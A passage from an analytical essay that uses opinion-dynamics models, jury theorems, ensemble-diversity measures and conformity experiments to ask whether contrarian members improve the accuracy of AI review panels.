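- Among permanent contrarians, the lead is reversed and only two thirds as large as in the whole population. A contrarian whose own vote decides the group has to leave the side it has just helped to win, which weakens its opposition.

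The two must add up to the lead in the whole population, so 2(1 − x) − (2/3)x = 1. This gives x = 3/8, or 0.375, close to the 0.39 in the simulation.

*When Does Diversity Matter?* (Jędrzejewski and Mendes, 2025) derives a similar but more general result for populations in which each agent follows one of two rules. Fixed and changing roles give the same outcome if, at every level of support, the probability of switching from A to B plus the probability of switching from B to A is equal for the two rules.

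Galam's rules fail this condition. At an even split, a conformist changes its opinion only if both other members disagree with it, which has probability 1/4 in each direction, for a total of 1/2. A contrarian changes whenever it has voted with the majority, which has probability 3/4 in each direction, for a total of 3/2. *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (Jędrzejewski and Mendes, 2026), a later review of such models, lists Galam's among those in which fixing the roles changes the numbers but not the general behaviour. That fits the simulation, where the threshold moved but did not disappear.

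Suppose a panel of nine reviewers met in groups of three and mixed between rounds. Two rotating contrarians, or 22% of the panel, would exceed the threshold for occasional contrarians, but it would take four permanent ones to exceed the threshold for permanent contrarians. These numbers are rough guides, because the model assumes far more than nine agents.

If all nine always met as a single group, the thresholds would not apply. With two permanent contrarians and seven conformists, the verdict that won the first round would win every later one, because the seven would always outvote the two. If each of the nine instead had a 20% chance of acting as a contrarian in each round, the majority would change only when at least five did so, which would happen in about 2% of rounds. In the large population, a fifth of agents acting this way would erase the majority.

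Stauffer and Sá Martins also tested agents that do not mix freely. They placed agents on a square grid, let them wander, and treated each cluster of neighbours as a discussion group. Some agents were permanent contrarians. When agents occupied a quarter of the grid, even a small share of contrarians prevented a lasting majority. At 55% occupancy, the majority survived up to a contrarian share of about 0.40, much as in the version without a grid. Above about 59% occupancy, one cluster spanned the whole grid and its initial opinion dominated. The effect of contrarians therefore depends heavily on who talks to whom, which a panel's designer can choose.

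### The elections as evidence

Some of the elections that Galam set out to explain were very close. *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* cites margins of 537 votes in Florida in 2000 and 24,755 votes, out of more than 38 million, in Italy in 2006.

Galam attributes such results to a contrarian share above the threshold, but the model also produces close results below it. With 10% contrarians, a small lead grows by only a fifth per round, so an opinion that starts at 49% still has 47.5% after five rounds. Galam argues that real campaigns end well before opinion reaches an attractor. A close result is therefore compatible with a contrarian share of 10% or 20%, although the two shares lead to opposite long-term outcomes in the model. A clear victory would not show that the share is below the threshold either, because a large majority takes many rounds to disappear even when contrarians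 exceed the threshold.

Variants of the model can fit lopsided results too. Borghesi and Galam let voters react to published polls, so that only supporters of the leading opinion act as contrarians. If fewer than one in nine of these supporters do so, the population can settle on a stable majority, or, if it starts near an even split, the lead can change hands unpredictably. If the share is between one in nine and about 30%, only the unpredictable changes of lead occur. Borghesi and Galam suggest that this could explain both the close elections and the French presidential election of 2002, in which the winner took about 80% of the vote. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which outcome will occur.

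Close elections have other explanations. Devauchelle (2024), in *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections*, also starts from a model in which people copy those around them, and adds the influence of opinion polls. The population then divides into two equal camps that live in different places, with a sharp boundary between them. Galam's model has no geography, because everyone mixes with everyone. Maps of where each side's voters live could therefore help decide between the two explanations, but national totals cannot.

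Galam's record of forecasts is more impressive than his explanations of past results, but it provides little evidence about contrarians. Toth and Galam credit versions of his model with predicting the French rejection of the European constitution in 2005, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's victory in 2016, and they report that a forecast of a second Trump victory in 2020 narrowly failed. The French forecast came from a version in which a minority opinion spreads through shared prejudices, without any need for contrarians. To test the contrarian model, someone would have to measure how often people leave a discussion holding the opposite of the majority view, before the election the model is supposed to explain.

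## What the models predict when one answer is correct

Unlike an election, a code review has a correct result. To apply Galam's model to a review, one can call opinion A the correct verdict and opinion B the wrong one without changing the equations.

If fewer than one in six agents are contrarians, the initial majority wins whether it is right or wrong, so a majority vote after the discussion gives the same verdict as one before it. Above one in six, opinion drifts to an even split and the verdict becomes random. If the initial majority was right on 90 items out of 100, then once the drift is complete, about 5 of the 10 wrong verdicts would be corrected and about 45 of the 90 right ones would become wrong.

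If 10% of agents act as contrarians, about 15% still hold the correct verdict after a wrong majority has won, instead of none. Suppose some of the agents in error then see a failing test and immediately switch to the correct verdict. That verdict will start to spread if its support rises above 50%. This requires more than half of the agents in error to switch if support starts at zero, but only about 41% of them if it starts at 15%, so contrarians provide a real but modest advantage. The surviving minority could not have supplied the test, since most of its members hold the correct verdict only because they have just opposed a wrong majority.

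### Contrarians and random answers

In Galam's model, occasional contrarians have exactly the same effect as a simple kind of noise. Suppose that in each round a random share 2x of the agents ignore their group and toss a coin, while everyone else follows the group's majority. Half of the coin tosses agree with the majority anyway, so the share of agents who end up against their group is x, just as it is with contrarians. If M is the share of agents whose group chose the correct verdict, support for that verdict after the round is:

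(1 − 2x)M + 2x · ½ = (1 − 2x)M + x

The right-hand side is Galam's equation for contrarians. Ten contrarians in a population of 100 are therefore equivalent to 20 random answerers. In both cases each agent independently ends up on its group's majority side with probability 1 − x, so someone who saw only the votes could not tell contrarians from random answerers.

The threshold of one in six for contrarians should then correspond to one in three for random answerers, and a published model gives the same figure. In *Inflexibility and independence*, Crokidakis and de Oliveira (2015) studied groups of three that ignore the majority rule with probability q. When a group does so, all three members reverse their opinions with probability f. The majority disappears once q exceeds 1/(1 + 4f). When f is one half, each member of a group that ignores the rule is equally likely to end up with either opinion,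 and the threshold is one third. Their formula for the size of the surviving majority also reduces to Galam's in this case.

Crokidakis and de Oliveira nevertheless distinguish contrarians from random answerers, because a contrarian depends on the group as much as a conformist does, while a random answerer doesn't need to know how the others voted.

An agent that opposes the majority is more disruptive than one that answers at random. In *Phase transition in the Galam's majority-rule model with information-mediated independence*, Oestereich, Pires and colleagues (2023) model contrarians as independent agents that can abandon their current opinion with a probability equal to its support in the whole population. By their formula, this lowers the threshold for losing consensus from one third to one fifth. A designer could get the same loss of consensus by using a larger number of agents that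 answer at random.

One contrarian has the same effect as two random answerers only if agents take turns in the role. If the roles are permanent, the method that gave a threshold of 3/8 for contrarians gives 1/2 for random answerers, so one contrarian has the same effect as only one and a third random answerers.

### What "not thermal noise" means

In his July 2026 paper, Galam concludes that contrarians "are not thermal noise", which seems to contradict this equivalence. His argument concerns detailed balance, the property that every change in a physical system at equilibrium happens as often as its reverse. A film of such a system would look statistically the same run backwards. To test for detailed balance with Kolmogorov's criterion, one multiplies the probabilities of the steps around a loop of states in one direction, then does the same in the other direction. If the products differ,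 the system tends to go around the loop one way, and detailed balance fails.

Galam applies the test to a group of three whose members all update at once. His loop goes from one supporter of A to two, then to none, then back to one. Completing the loop in this direction requires agents to oppose their majority six times and follow it three times. The reverse direction requires them to oppose it four times and follow it five times. The ratio of the two products is (x / (1 − x))². At a contrarian share of 10%, this is 1/81, so the group is far more likely to go around the loop in the reverse direction.

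This distinguishes contrarians from the noise of equilibrium physics but not from random answerers, who oppose and follow their majorities with the same probabilities as contrarians and so give the same ratio of 1/81. The result also depends on the members updating together. Galam shows that if they update one at a time, the loop products are equal and the group has a reversible steady state. He still counts this version as out of equilibrium, because mixing the population imposes a distribution of opinions incompatible with detailed balance. That argument applies equally to random answerers.

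The failure of detailed balance makes the process irreversible, but the process can lead away from the correct verdict as easily as toward it. Exchanging the labels A and B produces a mirror-image loop with the same two products.

### When the agents share a bias

The closest analogue in Galam's work to a bias shared by all reviewers is a prejudice about how to break ties. In his 2025 paper, a group of four that splits evenly adopts whichever opinion its members' common prejudice favours. Reviewers might, for example, approve tidy-looking code whenever the arguments for and against it seem balanced.

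Take the extreme case in which every tie goes against the correct verdict. A group then adopts that verdict only if at least three of its four members already hold it, and without contrarians its support changes as follows:

p' = 4p³ − 3p⁴

The correct side wins only if it starts above a tipping point of about 77% of the population. If it starts at 90%, it grows to 95%, then 98%, and approaches unanimity. Ties become rarer as it grows, so the prejudice affects fewer outcomes.

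With 10% contrarians the equation becomes:

p' = 0.8(4p³ − 3p⁴) + 0.1

A population that starts 90% correct now falls to 86%, 82%, 78%, 73%, 66% and 57%. In the seventh round it drops to 44%, losing its correct majority, and then continues through 28%, 16% and 11% to about 10%. Even a population that starts unanimously correct ends up at about 10%. Contrarians keep switching away from the correct majority, which keeps producing ties, and the prejudice tips every tie in favor of the wrong answer.

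A milder prejudice requires more contrarians to do this damage, as Galam calculated for groups of four:

| Ties that go against the correct verdict | Contrarian share above which the initial majority no longer matters |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 11.4% |
| 50% (no prejudice) | 16.7% |

If there is any prejudice against the correct verdict, that verdict ends up in the minority once the share of contrarians is above the one in the table but below half the population. A prejudice of 60% is slight, but with just over 11.4% contrarians, support for the correct verdict eventually settles at about 16%, however many agents held it at the start. If the prejudice favoured the correct verdict, contrarians would help it just as much.

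The analogy with AI reviewers is imperfect because a panel of nine that votes as one group has no ties, and a shared blind spot affects the reviewers' first votes as well as their response to a deadlock. But the calculation shows a risk that the model without prejudice leaves out. Contrarians reduce the influence of the initial majority, so a small bias that acts in every round can determine the outcome.

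### When evidence keeps favouring the correct answer

The same mechanism can favour the correct answer. Suppose agents discuss an item in groups of three, and after each discussion 5% of those who are wrong recheck the work and find the mistake. Without contrarians, a wrong majority can persist indefinitely at about 94% of the agents, because those who find the mistake are mostly outvoted in their next group and change back.

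If 10% of agents also act as contrarians, no wrong majority can last. Support for the correct verdict rises to about 87%, wherever it started. More generally, a wrong majority can survive without contrarians if at most one in nine of the mistaken agents find the error in each round. Adding 10% contrarians lowers that limit to about one in 26.

This is the best case for contrarians that I can construct within Galam's model, and it has three weaknesses:

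- Starting from 6% support, the correct verdict needs 26 rounds to win a majority, far more than a review panel is likely to hold.
- Random answerers, at 20% of the population, produce exactly the same recovery.
- The reviewers must be able to find the mistake by themselves. In the hospital billing example, where no reviewer knows the coding rule, the rate of discovery is zero and contrarians have nothing to amplify.

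Research on robot swarms tests similar ideas, because a swarm often has to choose the best of several options. In *Miscommunication between robots can improve group accuracy in best-of-n decision-making*, Zakir, Dorigo and Reina (2023) used a voting rule modelled on honeybees looking for a new home. The rule produces a very stable consensus, which makes an early mistake hard to undo. In mathematical models and in swarms of 100 simulated and 50 real robots, they found that a certain amount of miscommunication could make the choice between two options more accurate. Miscommunication can weaken a wrong consensus, but accuracy improves only if the robots' own estimates favour the better option on balance.

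*Keep calm and vote on* (Canciani, Talamali and colleagues, 2019) simulated 100 robots choosing among two, four or six options, one of them better than the rest. The swarm decided when 80% of its members agreed. Up to 20% of the robots were contrarians, which always chose the least popular option among the messages they received. They slowed the decision and so reduced its accuracy, and the paper reports no benefit from them. Robots that kept changing their opinion at random caused deadlock. In a further test, giving just five of the 100 robots a fixed preference for a worse option was enough to make the swarm choose it under most voting methods.

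Canciani and colleagues designed these robots as attackers, so the test is somewhat unfair to contrarians. The attackers broadcast at every step, while ordinary robots broadcast more often the better their option seemed. The 80% requirement also penalizes anything that delays agreement. Still, the ordinary robots could measure the quality of the options for themselves, so access to evidence alone does not make contrarians useful.

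Noise can also be harmful when a group isn't stuck on a bad answer. *Bringing Leaders of Network Sub-Groups Closer Together Does Not Facilitate Consensus* (2024) reports a network experiment in which people had to agree on a colour, and false information about neighbours' choices made agreement rarer and slower. The experiment did not measure accuracy.

### Private noise and shared noise

How an error reaches the group also matters. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) had 600 people estimate a room's temperature in groups of four over 25 rounds. A thermometer always showed the true value, but the experimenters had told participants that it might be unreliable. From the second round on, participants also saw one another's previous estimates. Some groups saw these unaltered, while in others the experimenters changed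 them by up to 5 units, either separately for each reader (private noise) or once for everyone (shared noise).

Shared errors, where a participant's estimates were on average within 5 units of their peers' but at least 5 units from the truth, affected 4.1% of participants without noise, 2.9% with private noise and 7.5% with shared noise. Groups with shared noise also spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value than groups with private noise. Participants gave their peers' estimates about the same weight in both noise conditions, but private errors partly cancelled out across readers. In a group of four, shared noise causes three times as much variance in the group's average social signal as private noise.

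A contrarian's vote is closer to shared noise, since every other reviewer sees the same misleading vote. The comparison is inexact because the noise in the experiment was random, while a contrarian's error has a definite direction.

The evidence that private noise helps is weaker than the evidence that shared noise is worse. Neither kind reliably changed overall accuracy compared with no noise. People tended to guess too low, and those in the private-noise groups were about 3 units less biased than those in the groups without noise, both at the end and in the first round, before any communication. Their rooms happened to be cooler on average, and cooler rooms were easier to judge. Any benefit also depended on a correct thermometer reading in every round, which a panel with a shared blind spot does not have. Salahshour and colleagues also ran the task with GPT agents. The agents became less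 confident when there was noise, but shared noise misled them less than it misled people.

An unreliable member can help in another way if the others know how to interpret its choice. *Diversity Improves Speed and Accuracy in Social Networks* (2020) models rational agents who each gather private evidence until they have enough to decide. If the agents are identical, a wrong first decision leads about half of the network to choose wrongly too. If some are hastier than others, a hasty agent usually decides first, on little evidence, and a wrong choice convinces only other hasty agents. Their reactions can then reveal the better option to nearly everyone else. This benefit comes from the private evidence behind the agents' decisions, which a contrarian's vote lacks.

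### Rewarding members who are right when the majority is wrong

A designer could reward members whose disagreement turns out to be correct, instead of telling some members to disagree. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) studies such rewards in a model where many factors determine an outcome and each agent can observe only one.

Suppose three factors determine whether a company's profits will rise. Each is equally likely to point up or down, and their weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If everyone predicts from the heaviest factor alone, the group is wrong whenever the other two both point the opposite way, which happens a quarter of the time. A fixed reward for each correct prediction gives nobody a reason to switch to a lighter factor. Agents do have a reason to switch if the reward is paid only to those who are right when fewer than half of the group are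 right. Once 40% of agents watch the heaviest factor and 30% watch each of the others, the majority is always right.

Mann and Helbing simulated this process with up to 10,000 factors, letting less successful agents imitate more successful ones. With 10,000 factors, their minority reward brought accuracy close to 100%. Sharing a fixed prize among everyone who was right, much as a prediction market does, achieved about 65%, which was worse than the roughly 80% achieved by spreading the agents evenly over the factors. With the shared prize, agents ignored 90% of the factors, which were individually unimportant but together mattered a great deal.

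The group benefits because agents move to evidence it has neglected. The model assumes that such evidence is available, that the factors are uncorrelated, and that the correct answer eventually becomes known so that rewards can be given. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion for people who decide one after another. It finds that a small amount of competition usually works better than a fixed reward for being right, provided that the rewards still depend on accuracy.

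Under Mann and Helbing's scheme, a contrarian that always opposed the majority would earn the minority reward at least as often as any informed dissenter, because it would be right every time the majority was wrong. In the three-factor example, with everyone else watching the heaviest factor, an agent that watched one of the others would be right 75% of the time and a contrarian only 25%, yet both would earn the reward equally often. This problem does not arise in the model, because its agents always vote according to the factor they watch. A designer who used such a reward to train or select AI reviewers would also have to penalize wrong dissent. The reward would also have gone to none of Kohli's nine judges on the 51 items that they all got wrong.

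## The arithmetic of adding contrarian votes to a panel

The simplest review panel has no discussion. Nine ordinary reviewers answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a code change is safe to merge, without seeing one another's verdicts. Suppose a designer adds m contrarians. Once the nine votes are in, the contrarians all vote for the side that is behind. The side with more of the 9 + m votes wins.

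### How many contrarians it takes to change a verdict

If the majority of the nine reviewers leads by d votes, m contrarian votes cut its lead to d − m. The vote is tied when m equals d, and the verdict flips when m is greater than d.

| Vote of the nine | Margin (d) | Contrarians for a tie | Contrarians to flip it | Majority right (Kohli) | Majority wrong (Kohli) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 54 | 62 |
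| 6–3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 93 | 51 |
| 7–2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 83 | 49 |
| 8–1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 140 | 38 |
| 9–0 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 290 | 29 |

The last two columns give the number of items at each split in Kohli's MNLI test, excluding the 111 items where each of the three labels received at least one judge's vote.

On a panel of nine ordinary reviewers, two contrarians are enough to flip a 5–4 verdict, but a unanimous verdict takes nine to tie and ten to flip. With ten contrarians, the panel always returns the opposite of what its ordinary reviewers concluded. Contrarians were supposed to fix shared blind spots, but these produce unanimous errors, which take the most contrarians to flip.

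Replacing a reviewer with a contrarian does even less than adding one. Among the other eight reviewers, either one side leads by at least two votes, which a single contrarian cannot overcome, or the vote is tied, which leaves the contrarian no majority to oppose. The panel also loses one reviewer's opinion.

### When flipping a verdict helps

Flipping all verdicts with a given margin corrects the wrong ones and spoils the right ones, so it helps only if the majority at that margin is wrong more than half the time. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the general formula for voters who are statistically interchangeable. If p(k) is the probability that exactly k of N voters are right, a majority of k votes is right with probability:

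p(k) / [p(k) + p(N − k)]

If nine independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, the majority has a 70% chance of being right when the vote is 5–4. When the vote is 9–0, the odds that it is right are about 2,050 to 1. Flipping the majority verdict would make such a panel less accurate at every split.

Correlated errors make large majorities less reliable, but not necessarily wrong more often than right. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) models the correlation by letting items vary in difficulty. Each item has its own probability that a reviewer gets it right, and reviewers err independently on any given item. For nine judges with the average accuracy (67.5%) and error correlation (0.391) of Kohli's panel, the model predicts that all nine will be right on 28.8% of items and all nine wrong on 4.7%. Kohli observed 29.0% and 5.1%. In a yes-or-no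 version of this model, the majority is more likely to be right than wrong at every margin if the average reviewer is right more than half the time. A 5–4 majority has only a 53% chance of being right.

In Kohli's data, the 5–4 majorities were right on 54 of 116 items. Flipping them would have produced a net gain of at most eight correct items, which is small enough to be chance. The gain would probably have been smaller, because with three labels the runner-up can also be wrong. Four contrarians would also have flipped the 6–3 verdicts, for a net loss of at least 34 items. Ten contrarians would have increased the loss to at least 431.

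A unanimous panel can be wrong more often than right, at least in theory. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is always wrong, the other two are usually right, and nobody knows which voter is which. A unanimous vote is always wrong because it includes the voter who is always wrong. If the two good voters are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 64% of the time, and a rule that follows split votes but opposes unanimous ones is right 68% of the time. The example depends on negatively correlated errors, meaning that a voter is less likely to be right if another one is. AI reviewers' errors, however, are positively correlated.

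*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a study by a company that sells evaluations of web pages, used a panel made up of repeated votes by one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The panel judged which of two versions of a page had won a real trial with customers. In a test on 33 unanimous verdicts, it chose the original page six times and was wrong each time, so flipping those six verdicts would have corrected them all. But the new version had won 31 of the 33 trials, and always choosing it would have given the same 31 right answers without a panel. Flipping all 33 verdicts would have given only eight. The high success rate of new versions would have justified flipping the six, but nobody could have learned that rate from the votes on a single page.

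### Why a contrarian's vote adds no information

Anyone who has seen the nine ordinary votes can work out the contrarian's vote, so it adds no information about the code under review. For every way of counting the ten votes, there is a way of counting the original nine that gives the same verdict on every item. This remains true if the contrarian acts only some of the time, because the coin toss that decides when it acts is unrelated to the code.

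Contrarians can still change the outcome of a simple majority vote, but the designer could get the same result by changing the voting rule. If ties count as rejections, adding one contrarian has the same effect as requiring six approvals from the nine reviewers, which may be a sensible precaution. Adding two has the same effect as reversing every 5–4 verdict and leaving the rest alone, a rule few designers would knowingly choose.

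A contrarian is usually wrong, but reversing its vote adds no information because the reversed vote just repeats the majority's verdict. Reversal does help when a reviewer is independent. Shapley and Grofman show that the best weight for an independent voter who is right with probability p is proportional to log[p / (1 − p)], which is negative if p is below one half. An independent reviewer who is wrong 70% of the time is therefore as useful, once its vote is reversed, as one who is right 70% of the time.

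Liu defines the shared-error floor as the rate at which a whole panel gives the same wrong answer, and points out that no measure of agreement can detect these errors. For panels of four models, the floor was 0.4% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, 3.0% on the graduate science questions of GPQA, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with ten options per question. Some of the shared science errors came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

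### Why diversity scores mislead

A designer who judges a panel by its effective number of votes would see a large improvement from adding contrarians. A contrarian is wrong whenever the majority is right, so its errors are negatively correlated with everyone else's. In a yes-or-no version of Liu's model with Kohli's averages, the correlation with each reviewer is about −0.6. (The lowest value mathematically possible for such a panel is about −0.68.)

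Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 votes. With one contrarian added, the mean over all 45 pairs is:

(36 × 0.391 − 9 × 0.6) / 45 = 0.193

The effective number of votes rises to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.193), or about 3.7, although the panel has no new information. With three contrarians, the formula gives 10.5 effective votes for a panel of 12, and with four, 17 for a panel of 13. Yet three contrarians would lower the model panel's accuracy from 71% to 69% if a coin toss decided ties.

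The formula goes wrong because it measures only how much the panel's average vote varies. Contrarians reduce that variation by pulling the average toward an even split, not toward the correct answer. When voters are equally accurate, less variation usually means a more accurate majority. Kaniovski (2008) proves a theorem in which negative correlation raises a jury's accuracy, but it applies to homogeneous juries. A panel with contrarians isn't homogeneous, because a contrarian is far less accurate than the other members.

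A theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 takes both correlation and accuracy into account. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Ladha's work with showing that negative dependence between groups can help a majority even when some voters are poorly informed. In the version given by Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, L is the amount by which the expected number of right votes exceeds half the panel, and V is the variance of the number of right votes. If L is positive, the majority is right with a probability of at least:

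L² / (L² + V)

For the model panel of nine, L is 1.58 and V is 8.15, so the theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 23.4%. Adding one contrarian reduces V to 6.09 but also reduces L to 1.37, so the guarantee rises only to 23.5%. The bound is weak, since the panel's actual accuracy is about 71%, but it shows that the gain in diversity and the loss in accuracy almost exactly cancel. With eight contrarians, L is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

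Machine-learning researchers have met the same problem when combining classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten different measures of diversity, because the field had no accepted definition. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, derived one from the majority vote itself:

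majority error = average individual error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is the share of votes that dissent from correct majorities, and bad diversity is the share that dissent from wrong ones, both averaged over all items. Dissent from a correct majority does no harm, because the panel still gets the item right. When the majority is wrong, a dissenting vote is correct but doesn't change the panel's decision.

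Nine reviewers who always agree and are right on 90 items out of 100 have an average error of 10%. Both kinds of diversity are zero, so the majority's error is also 10%. A contrarian who joins them is wrong on the 90 items they get right. The average error rises to 18%, good diversity to 9% and bad diversity to 1%, so the majority's error is 18 − 9 + 1, which is still 10%. The apparent benefit of good diversity only offsets the errors that the contrarian added.

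The way errors overlap can still make a large difference to the majority's accuracy. Brown and Kuncheva describe three classifiers that are each right 60% of the time. If exactly two are right on 90% of items and none on the rest, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all three are right on 40% of items and only one on the rest, the majority is right 40% of the time. To move a panel from the second pattern toward the first, a designer needs reviewers who are right where the others are wrong. A contrarian increases both good and bad diversity. Brown and Kuncheva suggest that an improvement on DECORATE, an algorithm that trains classifiers to disagree with the ensemble wherever possible, might increase only the good kind.

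### An objection backed by evidence

Suppose the added agent has no vote but can raise an objection, such as a failing test or a rule that the code breaks. Let h be the chance that its objection overturns a wrong verdict and f the chance that it overturns a right one. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them. If an overturned wrong verdict becomes right, the agent would correct 29h verdicts on average and make 290f right ones wrong. It therefore helps only if h is more than ten times f. For example, an agent that overturns half of the wrong verdicts must overturn fewer than 5% of the right ones to help.

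More generally, an added vote helps only if the ratio h/f exceeds the odds that the original verdict is right. A contrarian whose opposition counts equally on every item has h equal to f, so it helps only where those odds are below one, which is also the condition for flipping the verdict to help. An agent that looks at the code can do better because its success can depend on whether the code is faulty.

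The required ratio varies with the panel and the task. It is 3.7 for Kohli's 8–1 verdicts and 1.8 for the 6–3 verdicts. If the questions had been yes-or-no, all 51 items that every judge got wrong would have been unanimous errors, and the ratio for unanimous verdicts would have been 5.7 instead of ten. In Liu's tests, unanimous panels were right 76.9% of the time on GPQA, which gives a ratio of 3.3. On MATH-500 they were right 99.5% of the time, which gives a ratio of 199. An objector that caught every unanimous error on MATH-500 would still do net harm if it overturned 1% of the right answers.

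Both h and f also depend on who rules on the objection, and a more persuasive objector may raise both. On Kohli's unanimous items, an objector with h = 50% and f = 2% would correct about 15 verdicts and spoil about 6. An objector with h = 80% and f = 10% would correct about 23 but spoil about 29.

These calculations treat both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. For a hospital, merging a faulty billing change could be much worse than delaying a sound one, which justifies a higher f when the panel has approved a change. But if a wrong approval did more than ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection, and unanimous approvals were right ten times out of eleven, the same reasoning would lead to the awkward conclusion that rejecting every change is better than trusting the panel's approvals without further checks.

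### Checking an item instead of flipping it

An objection could instead send the item to a human expert or a more thorough test. If that check always finds the right answer, a false alarm wastes a check but does not make the verdict wrong, so the objector's f can be much higher.

With h = 50% and f = 20%, letting objections overturn unanimous verdicts would correct about 15 wrong verdicts and overturn 58 correct ones. Using objections to request checks would also correct about 15, without spoiling any, and would require about 73 checks, or five for each error found. Checking every unanimous verdict would take 11 checks per error. An objector can therefore help select which verdicts to check even when it is far too unreliable to decide them.

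A contrarian that objects every time is no use as a filter. A designer could add contrarians to create ties and send the tied items for checking, but the margin of the original vote already identifies those items.

Many systems check only the items that reviewers disagree on. Liu tested a version that calls two models first and two more only if the first two disagree. On MATH-500, it matched the accuracy of the full four-model panel with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem instead of four. The average is low because the models disagree mostly on hard problems. But if the first two models make the same error, the system does not call the other two.

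In Kohli's test, checking all 681 divided items would have found 251 errors, or one per 2.7 checks, but none of the 29 unanimous errors. If only some items can be checked, the divided ones are the better place to start, but the designer has to reserve some checks for unanimous items to find any errors there. Checking a random tenth of Kohli's unanimous verdicts would have found about three errors, enough to reveal the problem while leaving most of the errors uncorrected.

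A panel can also decline to give a verdict. Dooskin's panel ruled on 49% of pages when it required one side to lead by at least 60% of the votes. This avoids some mistakes, but somebody still has to decide the remaining pages.

### When unanimity is a warning

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives an argument for distrusting unanimity itself. It considers witnesses trying to pick out a criminal from a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if not. But 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect matches the description, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

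Suppose that half of all suspects are guilty. If three witnesses all pick the same suspect, the probability of guilt is about 94%, but if ten do, it is only about 58%. Each honest witness misses the culprit almost half the time, so ten would rarely all agree, and their agreement suggests a biased line-up. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty.

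The same effect can occur in a review panel. In the earlier example, nine reviewers are all wrong on one item in ten and independently right 78% of the time on the rest. They are unanimously right on about 9.6% of all items and unanimously wrong on 10%, so a unanimous verdict is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. An 8–1 verdict is almost always right, because this panel's shared errors are always unanimous.

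Flipping the unanimous verdicts would help this panel by only about 0.4 percentage points. It helps because the reviewers err often and independently outside their blind spots, so they are rarely unanimous there. Real panels also face many easy items, on which every reviewer is right. Liu's four models were unanimous on 85% of the MATH-500 problems.

A designer can test for the effect by comparing unanimous and nearly unanimous verdicts on items with known answers. Unanimity was a good sign in Kohli's panel, where unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and 8–1 verdicts 78.7%. In Dooskin's panel, on trials with statistically significant results, agreement with the actual winners (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.31 for verdicts with a margin of at least 60% and 0.17 for unanimous ones. The margins of error are too wide to establish a decline, but there is no sign that unanimity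 added reliability. In another test, all 31 unanimous verdicts matched those from an earlier run, so repeating the vote would not have exposed the errors.

Even when the argument applies, it usually supports doubting a unanimous verdict rather than reversing it. In Gunn and colleagues' model, the probability of guilt falls toward 50% as more witnesses agree, but never below it, because biased line-ups are equally likely to involve guilty and innocent suspects. It would fall below 50% only if most of the biased line-ups involved innocent people. The equivalent for a review panel might be an attacker who writes faulty code to get past AI reviewers. If such submissions outnumbered the sound ones that everyone approves, rejecting unanimously approved code would make sense, but a designer would need evidence from outside the votes to know that they did.

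## Experiments on dissent in human groups

A dissenter who only votes can change only the count, but one who joins a discussion might also change what the other members say or look for. Psychologists have studied this in human groups since the 1950s. Some of the dissenters they studied believed what they said, and others were playing a part.

### One ally against a unanimous majority

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch describes asking groups of seven to nine students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one student in each group were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they unanimously gave a wrong answer. The 123 real participants gave the same wrong answer 36.8% of the time on those rounds, although about a quarter of them never did. People judging such lines alone err less than 1% of the time.

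Larger majorities increased errors only up to a point. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Against 15 opponents, the rate was 31.2%.

Asch then gave the participant an ally who answered correctly. Participants with this ally made a quarter as many errors as those who faced a unanimous majority.

A dissenter who was also wrong still weakened the majority's influence. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose a less bad one, the majority's influence fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors matched the dissenter's choice. When the dissenter chose the worst line and the majority chose a less bad one, the error rate dropped to 9%.

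Asch's line task had two wrong answers per question, so a dissenter could disagree with a wrong majority and still be wrong. On a panel that can only approve or reject, a contrarian who opposes a wrong majority is right, and so would resemble Asch's correct ally. A contrarian who opposes a right majority would resemble Asch's single wrong opponent, who misled participants only 3.6% of the time even when they had nobody on their side. A useful objector needs to help when the majority is wrong and do little harm when it is right, so these results are the best support for contrarians in the human experiments.

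The support has limits. Asch's participants could already see the right answer, so the ally only helped them state it. When Kohli's panel made an error, at least one judge usually had the right label, so a discussion would often include someone for an ally to support. An ally would have no one to support on the items that every judge got wrong. Having an ally also doesn't win the vote, since two correct students in a group of eight are still outvoted by six.

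Asch also gave participants a partner who answered correctly for the first six rounds and then joined the majority. During those six rounds, 18 of 27 participants resisted the majority completely. After the partner switched sides, errors rose to about the level of participants who had never had an ally. They rose less if the partner instead left the room for an appointment. A devil's advocate who argues against a code change and then votes to approve it acts like the partner who switched sides, so it may be better to give the advocate no vote.

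### Ideas, searches and decisions

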